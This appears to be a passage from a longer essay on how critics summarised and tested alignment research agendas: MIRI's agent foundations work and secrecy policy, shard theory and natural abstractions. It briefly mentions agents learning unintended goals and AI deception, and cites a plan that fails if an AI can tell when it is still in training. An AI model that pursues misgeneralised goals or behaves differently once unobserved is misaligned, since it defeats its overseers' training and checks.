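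Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that this research, if it matured, would significantly help people build aligned AI, and about 10% after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary. He had found no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to fix or design a real AI system. The best-known description, AIXI, defines an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, which would take unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he considered this a much weaker recommendation than MIRI's.

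Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, called the write-up a solid summary of Dewey's views and accepted much of the argument it attributed to MIRI. But he changed the third step. He thought small mistakes early in the design could make a system extremely hard to align, much as a decision about text strings in the C programming language was still causing security holes decades later. He thought a serious flaw would more likely lead to a system that didn't work, or one that developers could see was misaligned but couldn't fix, than to a catastrophe.

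Soares also gave less weight to the fifth step, because MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it considered easy to foresee. This confused Dewey, who had come to think that considering failures was a poor way to understand the research, and he asked for examples. Soares answered that MIRI expected the work to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once, such as deception and unstable goals, and that individual problems rarely matched individual failures.

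So Dewey's reconstruction was fairly close to an endorsed summary, with corrections to two of its five steps. But Soares still could not tell whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other about what counted as a basic insight or disagreed about how much such insights help engineers.

Dewey favoured approaches like Christiano's. Wei Dai, who had spent years questioning Christiano about amplification, suspected that these approaches looked more promising partly because fewer people had criticised them. Dewey partly agreed, but he had also found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought his approach would work.

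### "Realism about rationality"

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suspected that the two sides differed over something more basic. In September 2018 he called it "realism about rationality", a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation, but biologists have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was probably messy in the same way, and he connected this with his doubts about MIRI's research.

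Some readers welcomed the phrase, and one said using it was far easier than repeating the same endless debate. But Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, later called the idea a straw man of the view it was meant to describe. In his review, he said that rationality was, if anything, closer to fitness, and that the case for MIRI's research didn't depend much on whether it was. Biologists can't write down a formula for fitness, but they still need the theory of evolution. In Demski's version of the analogy, MIRI was urging biologists to discover that theory, while its critics were telling them they didn't need it.

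Ngo found the review helpful and accepted that his post had flaws. He had thought MIRI wanted to know how intelligence functions, but now thought it wanted to know what intelligence is, much as a physicist might ask what electricity is after learning how current depends on voltage. His remaining doubt was whether a theory of intelligence would make sense in the limit of perfect rationality, where MIRI seemed to be doing much of its work. Demski partly agreed, but objected that logical induction wasn't an example of such work, because its purpose was to describe reasoners with limited computing power.

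Ngo eventually added a note at the top of his post saying that one of his later comments explained his point better. So anyone who wanted to answer him had to look for his view in a comment, too.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, proposed another way to state the disagreement. People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python doesn't think about the circuits underneath, because the lower layers almost never give a wrong answer. A rough theory can support one layer, as rough theories of management help people run companies. But Shah thought it very hard to build a second layer on top. MIRI's theories would have to change how people do machine learning, and that would have to lead to safe advanced AI. Shah counted this as at least two layers and expected the theories to remain too rough for it, though he said he had low confidence in this.

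Issa Rice, who had indexed Christiano's discussions, tried to sort out these positions in *Something like realism about rationality*, a page of working notes. He put "something like" in the title because people disagreed about what the dispute was. He guessed that Ngo doubted whether a precise theory could exist, and that Shah doubted whether having one would help. He couldn't tell which of these doubts Dewey had expressed. Partway through the notes, he wondered whether he was confused mainly because he didn't know what "precise" meant.

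### Rice's possible worlds

In 2020 Rice published a fuller attempt, which described three "worlds". In each, a different argument was MIRI's main reason for doing the work and the real subject of the dispute. He considered only the strong claim that this was the most important kind of technical alignment research and that neglecting it would probably be disastrous. Plenty of critics could have accepted the weaker claim that the work was worth something.

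In World 1, researchers are confused about basic ideas, such as how an agent should think about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Becoming less confused would help developers predict, notice and fix safety problems, even if it never produced an exact theory. Rice quoted passages that fit this account from four people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, but they had also written things that fit other accounts, so he wasn't sure this was their view. A critic could reject this case by arguing that a rough theory wouldn't help enough.

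In World 2, MIRI is looking for a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from scratch. Knowing how to do this would also help them roughly predict how other systems would behave, including those made by machine learning. A critic could argue that no such theory exists, or that it exists but would not help.

In the more ambitious World 3, researchers could use the theory directly to predict what any agent would do, even an opaque neural network. Rice mostly doubted that MIRI was aiming for this, but thought some of MIRI's critics might believe it was.

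He then combined the worlds into one logical formula. Let A be the claim that safety research based on machine learning is not promising. Let B be the claim that even a rough theory of rationality would help to align AI, C that a precise theory can be found, D that people could use it to align AI, and E that a theory can be found that predicts arbitrary agents. The strong case for MIRI's research is then:

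A and (B or (C and D) or E)

A critic who disproves C removes only the middle option. If B is true, the case survives even if the critic also disproves D and E. Disproving A would defeat the case, but A is about other people's research, so arguing against it requires no knowledge of MIRI's. At worst, the two sides would have to settle all five claims, because if A and C are true but B and D are false, the case depends on E. Rice therefore wanted proponents to say which combination of claims they thought was true, or to confirm that they relied on more than one argument.

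Rice got partial answers. One commenter thought Worlds 1 and 2 were roughly right, but had not checked this with any of MIRI's researchers and noted that they had different views of how aligned AI was most likely to be achieved. Another thought Rice had missed the possibility that the research might deserve priority because it was likely to be needed and few other people were doing it, even if it would never be enough to build a safe agent.

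Ngo placed himself in World 1. He wanted people to become less confused about intelligence, but he expected more from cognitive science than from mathematics and logic. He also admitted that he had more than once criticised MIRI's research and later realised he had missed what mattered to the people doing it. He partly blamed the lack of a clear position, which meant critics had to work out what the position was before they could argue against it.

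### Four cases, and objections that reach only some of them

Rice and David Manheim turned the post into a paper after reviewing published and informal writing and consulting people who had taken a position. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) lists four cases. The last three correspond to Rice's worlds, and the first is the weaker claim he had set aside.

| Case | What the research has to deliver | Who had argued for it | Main objections |
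|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for safety | Wei Dai | The work may speed up AI capabilities |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agents, with or without an exact theory | Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI | A rough theory is too far removed from real systems; other research also reduces confusion |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe agent | Demski, who thought it possible | No such theory exists, or it would not help with real systems |
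| Prediction | A theory that predicts how any agent will behave | John Wentworth, who did not work at MIRI | The same as for precise specification |

Rice and Manheim use logical notation to separate the last two cases, which are easy to confuse. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict an advanced AI system x well enough to be satisfied with it. Precise specification needs only ∃x P(x), meaning that at least one such system exists and people could build it. Prediction needs ∀x P(x), meaning that the theory works for every system, including ones built by people who have never heard of it. If the theory failed on a single opaque neural network, the second claim would be false, but the first could still be true.

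Other objections also apply to only some of the arguments. Taylor's 2017 summary of Christiano's views included the claim that good reasoning may turn out to be "messy" in its details. If so, there may be no exact theory to find, and the arguments from precise specification and prediction both fail. The deconfusion argument survives, because a field can become less confused without an exact theory, as physicians learn a great deal about the body without expecting to write down its equations. Shah's objection is instead a problem for deconfusion, if a rough theory is all MIRI delivers. He thought such a theory could not support enough layers to be useful. Someone who expected an exact theory could accept his reasoning and continue the research.

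Dewey's doubts about AIXI also raise the possibility that a theory might be exact and correct but take too much computing power to use in a real system. That is an objection to precise specification, and perhaps to prediction, but a weak one against someone who only wanted to think more clearly. Arguing that Christiano's approach was better would not answer Dai either, because Dai had never claimed that decision theory was the best thing to work on.

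MIRI's supporters could sometimes escape a criticism by moving to another argument for the research, but there was an innocent explanation. Different people held different views, and Rice and Manheim found that proponents had sometimes used more than one argument or left it unclear which they were using. To pin down the argument, a critic had to name a person as well as an agenda. Rice and Manheim's paper found nobody at MIRI who had made the argument from prediction, for example, but Wentworth considered it true and sufficient to make this research the highest priority. A critic could therefore attribute that argument to him, but not to MIRI.

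One objection applies even to incidental utility. Research that helps people understand reasoning may also help them build more capable AI, leaving less time to make it safe. Rice and Manheim report that Dai made this argument several times and cited it as a reason he stopped researching decision theory. MIRI had a similar worry, but responded by keeping its results private.

### Research kept inside the institute

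In November 2018 Soares announced that most new results at MIRI would stay internal unless MIRI specifically decided to release them. The policy applied mainly to research MIRI had begun in 2017, which included a search for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align more easily than the machine learning of the time. MIRI kept publishing some of its agent research, including Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*.

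Soares gave several reasons for keeping the work private. MIRI felt it was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He also doubted outsiders would get much from those ideas. The researchers worried that becoming less confused might advance AI capabilities. They had also found that they thought more freely when they could tell a colleague about an idea before deciding whether it was safe to publish.

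The argument about time is plausible. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the considerable time that senior MIRI staff had spent on its review as one of its reasons for making the grant. The staff had predicted the review's verdict and did not think anyone would learn much from it. But at least some explanations took little time. Dewey's exchange with Soares took only a few comments and corrected a misreading that had persisted through more than 100 hours of work.

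Whether the worry about capabilities justified secrecy depends on how much MIRI's research mattered, which the critics were questioning. If Shah was right that the theories were too rough and too remote to affect real AI systems, publishing them was unlikely to make those systems more powerful, but the danger was more serious if MIRI was right about their importance. To judge the policy, outsiders needed to know how good the research was, which they couldn't find out because the policy kept it private.

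Shah used the policy as a clue to what MIRI believed. He reasoned that the secrecy would make sense if a true understanding of rationality could lead directly to a design for advanced AI. Demski replied that this was roughly his own view. He thought people might be able to build powerful AI without understanding it, but would need better understanding to align it with high confidence, and that the same knowledge could speed up capabilities. Shah's guess drew out a useful answer, but a reader who had only the policy to go on could just as easily have concluded that MIRI had little to show.

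Hiding results was also different from leaving the argument for them unclear. Rice needed to know whether MIRI was counting on a rough theory, an exact one or both, which didn't require seeing any unpublished mathematics. It is hard to see how answering him would have helped anyone build a more powerful system. Much of what critics were missing had never been written down, but once MIRI had a policy of withholding results, it was harder for them to tell what was unwritten from what was withheld.

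MIRI still received funding after it adopted its secrecy policy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) had already announced $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) reports a further $2,652,500 over two years, granted in February 2019, three months after the new policy. Donors without Open Philanthropy's access to MIRI's staff had less information for judging the work.

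In December 2020 MIRI said that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Outsiders couldn't check this diagnosis. The ideas might have been wrong, or they might have been good but needed more people or time. Another group could spend years on the same approach without knowing where MIRI got stuck.

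By January 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and its second was explaining the danger to the public. Research ranked below both. This weakened the argument that MIRI's researchers were too busy making progress on the 2017 research to explain it. The worry that publishing would advance AI capabilities could still be a reason to keep the details private, though it would apply less to an account of why the approach had failed.

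## Shard theory: a research programme summarised by people outside it

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope began developing shard theory in early 2022 and argued for it at length in a series of LessWrong essays over the following months. Although these essays were public, unlike MIRI's later results, several readers still found it necessary to write their own lists of what the theory claimed.

Shard theory is about how people, and perhaps AI systems, come to value things. In one of Turner and Pope's examples, a baby tastes juice, which triggers a reward signal in its brain. The signal strengthens whatever the baby was thinking and doing just before, such as reaching for a juice pouch, so the baby is more likely to do it again in similar situations. After enough repetitions the baby has a "juice shard", a learned influence on its decisions that is active when juice might be around and mostly dormant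 otherwise. Turner and Pope proposed that human values are collections of such influences. They expected neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to develop shards too, rather than the single fixed goal that many earlier arguments about AI risk assumed.

Turner was then a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises in one paragraph a post that was a 24-minute read, according to LessWrong's wiki entry, *shard theory*. The series had about a dozen posts. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) is a faster overview. It describes a child who learns to reach for a bright red lollipop, then finds that crying sometimes brings the lollipop within reach, so that one learned response builds on another. Turner praised the overview but thought it went too fast for new readers, calling it closer to "shard theory 201"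 than to "101".

An early critic, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, argued that many human values are highly heritable, which he took to contradict shard theory's core claims. A commenter replied that Miller had confused the theory with the view that people are born as blank slates. The same commenter thought shard theory was mostly a new name for the neuroscience-inspired ideas of the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, with some claims about AI added.

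### Nine theses, as of December 2022

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, found the existing introductions to shard theory long-winded. On 19 December 2022 he posted a summary of what he thought were its nine main theses "as of Dec 2022", and gave his opinion of each. He had talked with Turner several times but was not a member of the team, and he warned that he was "probably misrepresenting Team Shard's beliefs in a few places".

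| Thesis | Chan's opinion |
|---|---|
| 1. The best model of an agent is a collection of shards | Agents need a more detailed model than the usual one, but shards may be the wrong level of detail |
| 2. Most shards are about things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice, rather than raw sensations or reward | Capable agents probably do have such a picture |
| 3. Active shards "bid" for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped | Reinforcement learning and similar processes do shape what goes on inside agents |
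| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent pursues | It is a decent first approximation |
| 5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically in every situation will take control | Agents will probably become more coherent, but their shards might merge rather than compete |
| 6. An agent's values depend heavily on the course of its training and little on the design of its network | Some dependence on training is uncontroversial; he was confused about network design |
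| 7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards | Possible in principle, but hard in practice |
| 8. "Goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, is not a problem for alignment | Tackling alignment as one problem has merit, but splitting it up is still useful |
| 9. The theory is a good model of how humans form values | It does not match his own inner experience; he wanted to hear from experts |

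With the list, a critic could see which theses an objection affected. Chan pointed out that the theory might be wrong about humans and still describe AI systems, which start out with much less built in. So Miller's argument about heritability, if correct, would refute the ninth thesis and damage the theory's credibility, but somebody could still defend the other eight.

The list also made it easier to look for evidence. The seventh thesis claims that a description of an agent's training reliably predicts its values, and that developers can work backwards from the values they want to the training that would produce them. Chan tested the reliability claim against very small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. These networks represent numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies. Chan compared four networks that had the same design and data and differed only in their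 random starting point. Three of them used four main frequencies and the other used three, and the frequencies themselves varied.

This is weak evidence against the seventh thesis, because a frequency is not a value and a network can do the same sum with different frequencies. But it suggests a better experiment, in which researchers train a more complex agent many times with the same rewards and check whether it ends up pursuing the same things. The sixth thesis makes the result less certain, because if the course of training matters as much as the thesis implies, a small accident early on might give the agent values the developers did not intend.

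Chan criticised the fourth thesis, and Turner replied at length. An agent trained on a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may learn to go right instead of to get the coin. Chan argued that such mistakes would become rarer as developers trained systems on a wider range of tasks, because fewer substitute goals would match the reward every time. Training would then favour systems that aimed at the reward itself.

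Turner thought this kind of argument ignored the mechanism. He imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but not biology, and who predicts that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because armed wolves would have more surviving young. The advantage would be real, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle. Similarly, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a system has done. Turner gave the example of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft. If a glitch awarded a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions, AlphaStar would almost certainly never perform that sequence, so training would never reinforce it.

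Later in the thread, Turner estimated roughly a 2–5% chance that agents would end up mainly pursuing something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward for its own sake at least somewhat. Readers could not have inferred the second estimate from the fourth thesis, and it makes his position look considerably less extreme.

### What Chan could not supply

Chan found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. He was not sure how he would identify one in a neural network or even in himself. The theory also left open what form shards' bids take, how much weight each shard has and how an agent combines the bids into an action. Another reader asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether neurons move from one shard to another during training, and thought these questions could not be answered until there was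 a mathematical description.

This limited how far he could develop the theses. To illustrate the fifth, he used the example of a "be healthy" shard that steers a person away from a sweet shop. The person's sweet-eating shard then doesn't activate and so gets no further reinforcement. Chan offered a toy model in a footnote. Each shard i has a score zᵢ, and the agent follows its advice with probability

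e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Two shards with equal scores each have a 50% chance of determining what the agent does. If reinforcement raises one score by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the lower-scoring shard's chance falls to about 5%. If the gap grows to 10, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000. The model makes the thesis clear, but the formula is Chan's, so showing that it is unrealistic would not refute anything Turner or Pope had committed themselves to.

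Chan had more success with corrections than with definitions. He had compared shard theory with three other models of a mind, and people who worked on two of them told him he had described their models wrongly. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part that steers the learning. Chan had written that the steering part contained complex built-in drives such as disgust, while shard theory allowed only rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions to be innate. Byrnes replied that he more or less accepted that restriction too, so it did not separate the two theories. He thought the facial movements and feelings of disgust were innate, but people learned the concept of disgust and most of what disgusted them. In a note added to his post, Chan called his claim imprecise and linked to the reply. The other correction came from a commenter who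 had written about minds made of "subagents", and Chan conceded that he should have read that work first.

Nate Soares of MIRI, a critic of shard theory, gave Chan a $3,000 prize for the distillation and said he might pay $1,000 to $10,000 for others he liked. Turner had sketched a way to train an AI that reliably cares about diamonds, and Soares had objected, among other things, that it would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds rather than a generally capable AI. Soares thought the programme would fail, but a clearer account of it was useful to him as well as to its supporters.

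Soares also suggested stating each thesis in one sentence, condensing the whole theory to fit in a tweet, and listing what he called security assumptions, the conditions on which a plan critically depends. One of his examples, which he said was not about shard theory, was a plan that works only if the AI cannot confidently tell whether it is still in training. Chan put the nine theses at the top of his post. The list of assumptions would have been harder to write, because an outsider can summarise what a team has published but may have to guess which conditions its plan depends on.

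### Claims that people can accept separately

Leon Lang, who later worked with Chan on a summary of John Wentworth's agenda, wrote his own distillation without reading Chan's, to make it more independent. He and others had kept asking whether they agreed with shard theory, but he came to think this question was confused, because the theory was a collection of related claims and a person might accept some and reject others.

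Lang marked his level of agreement beside each claim and began with six that do not mention shards. He agreed, at least tentatively, with the first three: that people learn most of their complex values during their lifetimes, that alignment researchers should study how this happens, and that the details of training determine how an agent behaves. He was less sure about the other three. One was about whether advanced AI systems would choose actions purely for their consequences. Turner had told him that the exact claim was not yet public, so Lang could give only a vague version and admitted he didn't know the precise one.

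When he reached the claims about shards, he realised that the first was mostly a definition. "Shard" was the name for certain computations that had led to reward in the past, and he couldn't derive a testable prediction from that.

Lang and Chan also differ on what happens as an agent becomes more sophisticated. In Chan's fifth thesis, strategic shards take over and the rest lose influence. Lang draws on Turner's diamond proposal, in which the shards eventually understand one another and agree to divide the future according to each one's chance of winning a fight. Suppose an AI has a shard for human welfare that would have a 10% chance of winning. In Chan's toy model, that shard's influence could shrink to almost nothing, while under the bargain it would get a tenth of the future. For people living alongside that AI, which account is right might be the most important question about the theory.

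Jacy Reese Anthis had read several of the posts and found the details interesting but "couldn't quite see the big picture". *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (Anthis 2022) divided the programme into four parts. The hunch motivates a question with two halves. The first is how the human brain ensures alignment with its values, and the second is how developers can use the answer to align an AI with their own values. The theory is the gradually developing answer to the first half, and the insights are what researchers hope to take from it for the second. Anthis thought Turner and Pope were still mostly building a language for stating a theory, and that "value" could replace "shard" in their main post with little loss.

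Turner replied that calling the work a "theory" may have been a mistake, since it did not yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction about an agent trained on mazes where the exit is always red and always somewhere in the right half. He expected the agent to learn both to go right and to go to red things, and to do either competently depending on what it could see.

Anthis had also thought the founders used "shard theory" only for their account of human values, and not for their ideas about AI. Turner said the term could refer to either or both, depending on the context, and admitted that his own explanation was still somewhat ambiguous. Chan noted that the theorists themselves disagreed about whether the brain's reward circuitry could depend on its model of the world, which made it harder to say who could speak for the theory.

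### Turner turns to experiments

Another researcher later complained that shard theory's advocates were so keen to rebut the picture of AI as a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner replied that he had written about this in some detail, though only once. He said he had more to write, but "got stuck and burned out before I could get past the 101-level content".

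He gave several reasons. Some people had told him that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had thought of them long before, but they didn't seem to him to understand the ideas. He felt he wasn't getting many of his intuitions across. Theoretical progress also seemed less important to him until he had confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment. He was sick of posting on the site and decided to "just get results empirically".

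Much of what readers were missing was unwritten knowledge, which Turner might have supplied if the reception had been better. Some of it may have been hard to put into words, since he had tried to explain his intuitions and felt he had failed. The complaint that the ideas were old also had some basis. One reviewer thought most of the theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that other people had already published almost all of the true ones and the new vocabulary made the earlier work harder to find. Turner learned from LessWrong's review of its 2022 posts that more people had appreciated the series than he had realised, and one reader offered to interview him and write the introductory material.

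Turner and two junior researchers, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, experimented on a network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. Chan had suggested looking for shards in agents from the study that produced this network. The team's posts began with a set of predictions. They could make the mouse head for the top-right corner by adding a "top-right vector" to the network's internal activity. Turner considers the team's experimental work strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. Their work supports something like the first thesis, at least in a small network, but it barely tests the seventh, because nobody had to design a schedule of rewards that would produce chosen values.

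Pope continued to explain the theory in other formats, including a long AXRP interview released in June 2023. Turner has disowned some of his older work, but not shard theory. On his website he warns that many of his earlier posts on why AI systems might seek power wrongly treated reward functions as specifying goals. The site still presents the shard theory series, now with a summary of a few paragraphs. According to the summary, people and AI systems have many goals that are active only in some situations, so it seems acceptable for an AI to have an imperfect mixture of shards, as long as those that favour human welfare are strong.

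Chan's list does not include this last claim. Whether the claim is reassuring depends on the point on which his account and Lang's differ. Even a fairly weak concern for people would secure them something if shards bargain, but it might disappear altogether if the most strategic shards take over.

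## Natural abstractions: critics who had to write the agenda down first

John Wentworth spent several years studying whether very different minds end up using the same concepts. He worked out his answer in a long series of LessWrong posts, many of which added one small piece to earlier ones. Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, who had each summarised shard theory, wanted to criticise the result together with Erik Jenner. They first had to list Wentworth's claims and write out proofs he had only sketched.

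### The hypothesis

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that drops most of the detail about something and keeps what is useful for prediction. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it can ignore the cat's individual hairs because their effects are lost in noise before they reach the mouse.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system can fit in a summary much smaller than the system itself. He calls such a summary low-dimensional, meaning it takes few numbers to write down. The second is that a wide variety of minds converge on roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

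In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth gives the example of gas molecules bouncing around like billiard balls. An observer who is even slightly unsure how the molecules started soon loses almost all ability to predict them, and only the total energy remains useful. This limits a superintelligence as much as a person, so both have reason to arrive at the concept of energy.

Wentworth's plan for alignment depends on something similar being true of much more complicated concepts. Developers could then look through an AI's internal concepts, find one that describes what they want, and make it the target of the AI's planning. He calls this "retargeting the search". If the AI's concepts were alien, there might be nothing suitable to aim at. He also thinks interpretability researchers need a theory of abstraction, because without one they have to guess which pieces of a network represent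 a single concept. In his view, bad guesses are why so many pieces seem to represent several unrelated things.

### Nine claims instead of three

Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), separated two hypotheses that people sometimes treated as one. The universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The critics broke the agenda down further into nine claims and explained several of them with the example of a spinning gear.

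The first claim about universality is that most minds draw on the same small pool of information. One observer might track a gear's speed and another its temperature, but neither tracks the motion of one particular atom. Another claim is that the pool comes in separate pieces. A mind could in principle track speed multiplied by temperature, or any of endless other blends, but according to this claim hardly any mind does. Wentworth's three-part version doesn't mention this claim, although without it two minds could draw on the same information and still share no concepts.

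The second hypothesis concerns what gets into the pool. Anyone can estimate the gear's speed from any small patch of metal, because the information is repeated all over the gear. Wentworth had proposed two mathematical definitions of "repeated", and he told the critics he was less confident in these than in most of the other claims.

The critics had met Wentworth in person and shown him a draft, and he told them several things that were not in his posts. In 2022 he had mentioned a proof that would have given natural abstractions a convenient mathematical form. He now said that the proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance the result it was meant to prove was false. He also said that a theorem in his post on redundant information had a faulty proof sketch and might be false. A critic working only from the posts could have spent weeks refuting a proof that Wentworth had already given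 up.

The critics' appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, sorted Wentworth's posts into a reading order and recommended an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), for people who would rather not read them. Lang and Chan each wrote a formal proof of a theorem that Wentworth had published about a year and a half earlier. In another post, Wentworth had said that he would ignore some technical subtleties and hope that a mathematician would clean them up, and the critics pointed out that nobody had.

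### The Telephone theorem

The theorem Chan proved is named after the children's game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the first person whispers a colour and a three-digit number. Everyone passes the colour on correctly, but each listener has a one-in-ten chance of mishearing the number and passing on a random one. After 50 whispers, the chance that nobody has misheard the number is 0.9⁵⁰, or about one in 200. People far down the line know the original colour for certain and almost nothing about the original number.

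Let M₁ be the first message and Mₙ what the nth person has heard. The probabilities P(M₁ | Mₙ) contain everything the nth person can infer about the original. A whisper can destroy information about M₁ but can't restore any, because each person hears only the one before. The amount left can't fall below zero, so the losses must shrink towards zero. The theorem's conclusion is that P(M₁ | Mₙ) and P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) become equal in the limit as n grows, so neighbours far down the line draw almost the same conclusions about the original message.

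Wentworth applied this to the physical world, where the "people" are successive layers of matter around an object. In one summary he wrote that, in the long run, all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. He added that only "deterministic constraints", quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of a system, can conserve it perfectly.

Wentworth had cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". Formalising it revealed that nothing in the theorem limits the summary's size. If everyone in the line repeats an entire novel perfectly, the theorem still holds and the "summary" is the novel. Wentworth had mostly used the symbol fₙ for what the nth person can infer about the first message, which made it easy to imagine something small and simple. The missing limit became clear once the critics wrote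 P(M₁ | Mₙ) instead.

The constraints also don't have to be exact. Suppose the first person whispers "red" or "black", each equally likely, and the first whisper goes wrong 10% of the time, the second 1%, the third 0.1%, and so on. The first listener can be 90% confident of the original colour, the second 89.2% and the third 89.12%. The figure keeps falling but never goes below 89.1%. Some information about the colour survives however long the line is, although no two people in the line have exactly the same confidence.

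Wentworth knew this, and his original post had a section about it. But his later summary left it out, and the critics suspected that many readers had missed it because they learned the theorem from a summary.

### Criticisms and replies

Wentworth answered most of the criticisms in a long comment and accepted several of them.

The critics objected that Wentworth's theorems mostly described infinite distances, while most interesting concepts belong to the middle distances the theorems didn't cover. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth fully agreed and said this had been a major focus of his for the past couple of months. He later admitted the problem had turned out harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

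Wentworth disagreed with the critics about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Their positions share information, because knowing one tells you something about the other. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the critics' example these two numbers share no information. The amount of redundant information therefore depends on the description. Wentworth replied that physics has a preferred description, because things mainly affect what is near them, and it makes no sense to mix the states of distant patches of space. One of the critics was tentatively sceptical, since the centre of mass of a great many particles seemed a perfectly reasonable variable. A physicist in the comments said that attempts to define branches of the quantum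 wavefunction run into a similar problem, and that several researchers, including him, also rely on locality to solve it.

| Other criticisms | Wentworth's reply |
|---|---|
| The theorems measure how much information a mind has, but not whether it is in a usable form; a scrambled message may contain everything and be no help | He agreed, and had mostly been working on this for the past month |
| Almost two years after he announced the project, there had been no major experiments | He had run simple checks on small image networks; the details he was still working out were the ones where it was hard to know what an experiment was measuring |
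| Researchers may not need a theory of abstraction to define agents and values, just as people do useful probability theory without its formal foundations | People would have to try and fail at the problem many times before this was clear to them |
| Such a theory is unlikely to speed up alignment research in general | He thought success was more likely than they did, but didn't think this should be clear to others |
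| Interpretability researchers are already working out what the parts of networks represent | They had succeeded mainly with very small, simple circuits |

Several of these replies depend on reasons Wentworth did not expect outsiders to be able to check. His answer about agents and values resembles what Collins found among the laser builders, who could not get everything they needed from written sources. He may be right that people recognise the need for a theory of abstraction only after struggling without one. But a critic who hasn't had that experience cannot test the claim or tell it apart from a hunch.

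### An intuition in place of a proof

Wentworth's most revealing concession was about the first part of his hypothesis, that small summaries hold the information that is relevant far away. After sketching some theorems, he had written that this claim was "now basically proven", but in the next sentence he noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The critics replied that the claim was about dimension, so the theorems had left out the part that needed proving.

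Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited". For a while, he had treated "deterministic constraints" as practically implying "low-dimensional", because of intuitions from physics. In the gas example, the only information that lasts is a few conserved quantities, such as energy, so someone with cases like this in mind will expect conserved quantities to be few. He wrote that, in hindsight, the step was arguably not true in general and "at least not externally-legibly true", meaning that others couldn't see from his work that it was true.

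Wentworth based the missing step on an intuition that worked for familiar examples, though a reader who noticed the gap could reasonably have assumed he had an argument he hadn't written down. Ada's reliance on weak systems raises the same possibility, that what looks like unwritten knowledge is an untested assumption. Writing out the proof exposed Wentworth's assumption, because the word "low-dimensional" appeared in the conclusion but nowhere in the mathematics. Asking him for a longer explanation might not have exposed it, since he found the step natural.

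### When to make an argument precise

Wentworth defended his general practice of sketching proofs, arguing that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality. He knew that the theory would have to handle finite distances and approximations, but did not yet know how. A rigorous proof about the infinite case might therefore have been wasted work, so he had included only about as much detail as he expected to survive. He also thought that academics put too much effort into making their work easy to defend, at the expense of finding out what is true.

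One of the critics had not realised from the posts that Wentworth saw his results this way, and was sympathetic. The critics' own appendix advised researchers to work on the conceptual gaps before formalising further. But most of Wentworth's writing had given this critic the impression that a large part of the theory was finished, and Wentworth had once described the core theory as "80% nailed down".

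Wentworth said it wasn't important to help people find mistakes in places where he didn't think the formality was right anyway, but readers had no way of knowing which places those were. His defence justifies leaving a proof rough, but it doesn't justify calling a rough result proven. The critics also pointed out that a vague claim may have many precise versions, all of which a critic has to disprove, while a single counterexample is enough to disprove a precise claim.

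### Soares asks for small examples

Nate Soares of MIRI published a separate review less than two weeks later. He called his own review "half-assed" and thought the other critique was better overall. He based his review largely on conversations from about a year earlier, including some on a flight with Wentworth. Airline mishaps stretched that trip to about 36 hours, and Soares kept questioning him along the way.

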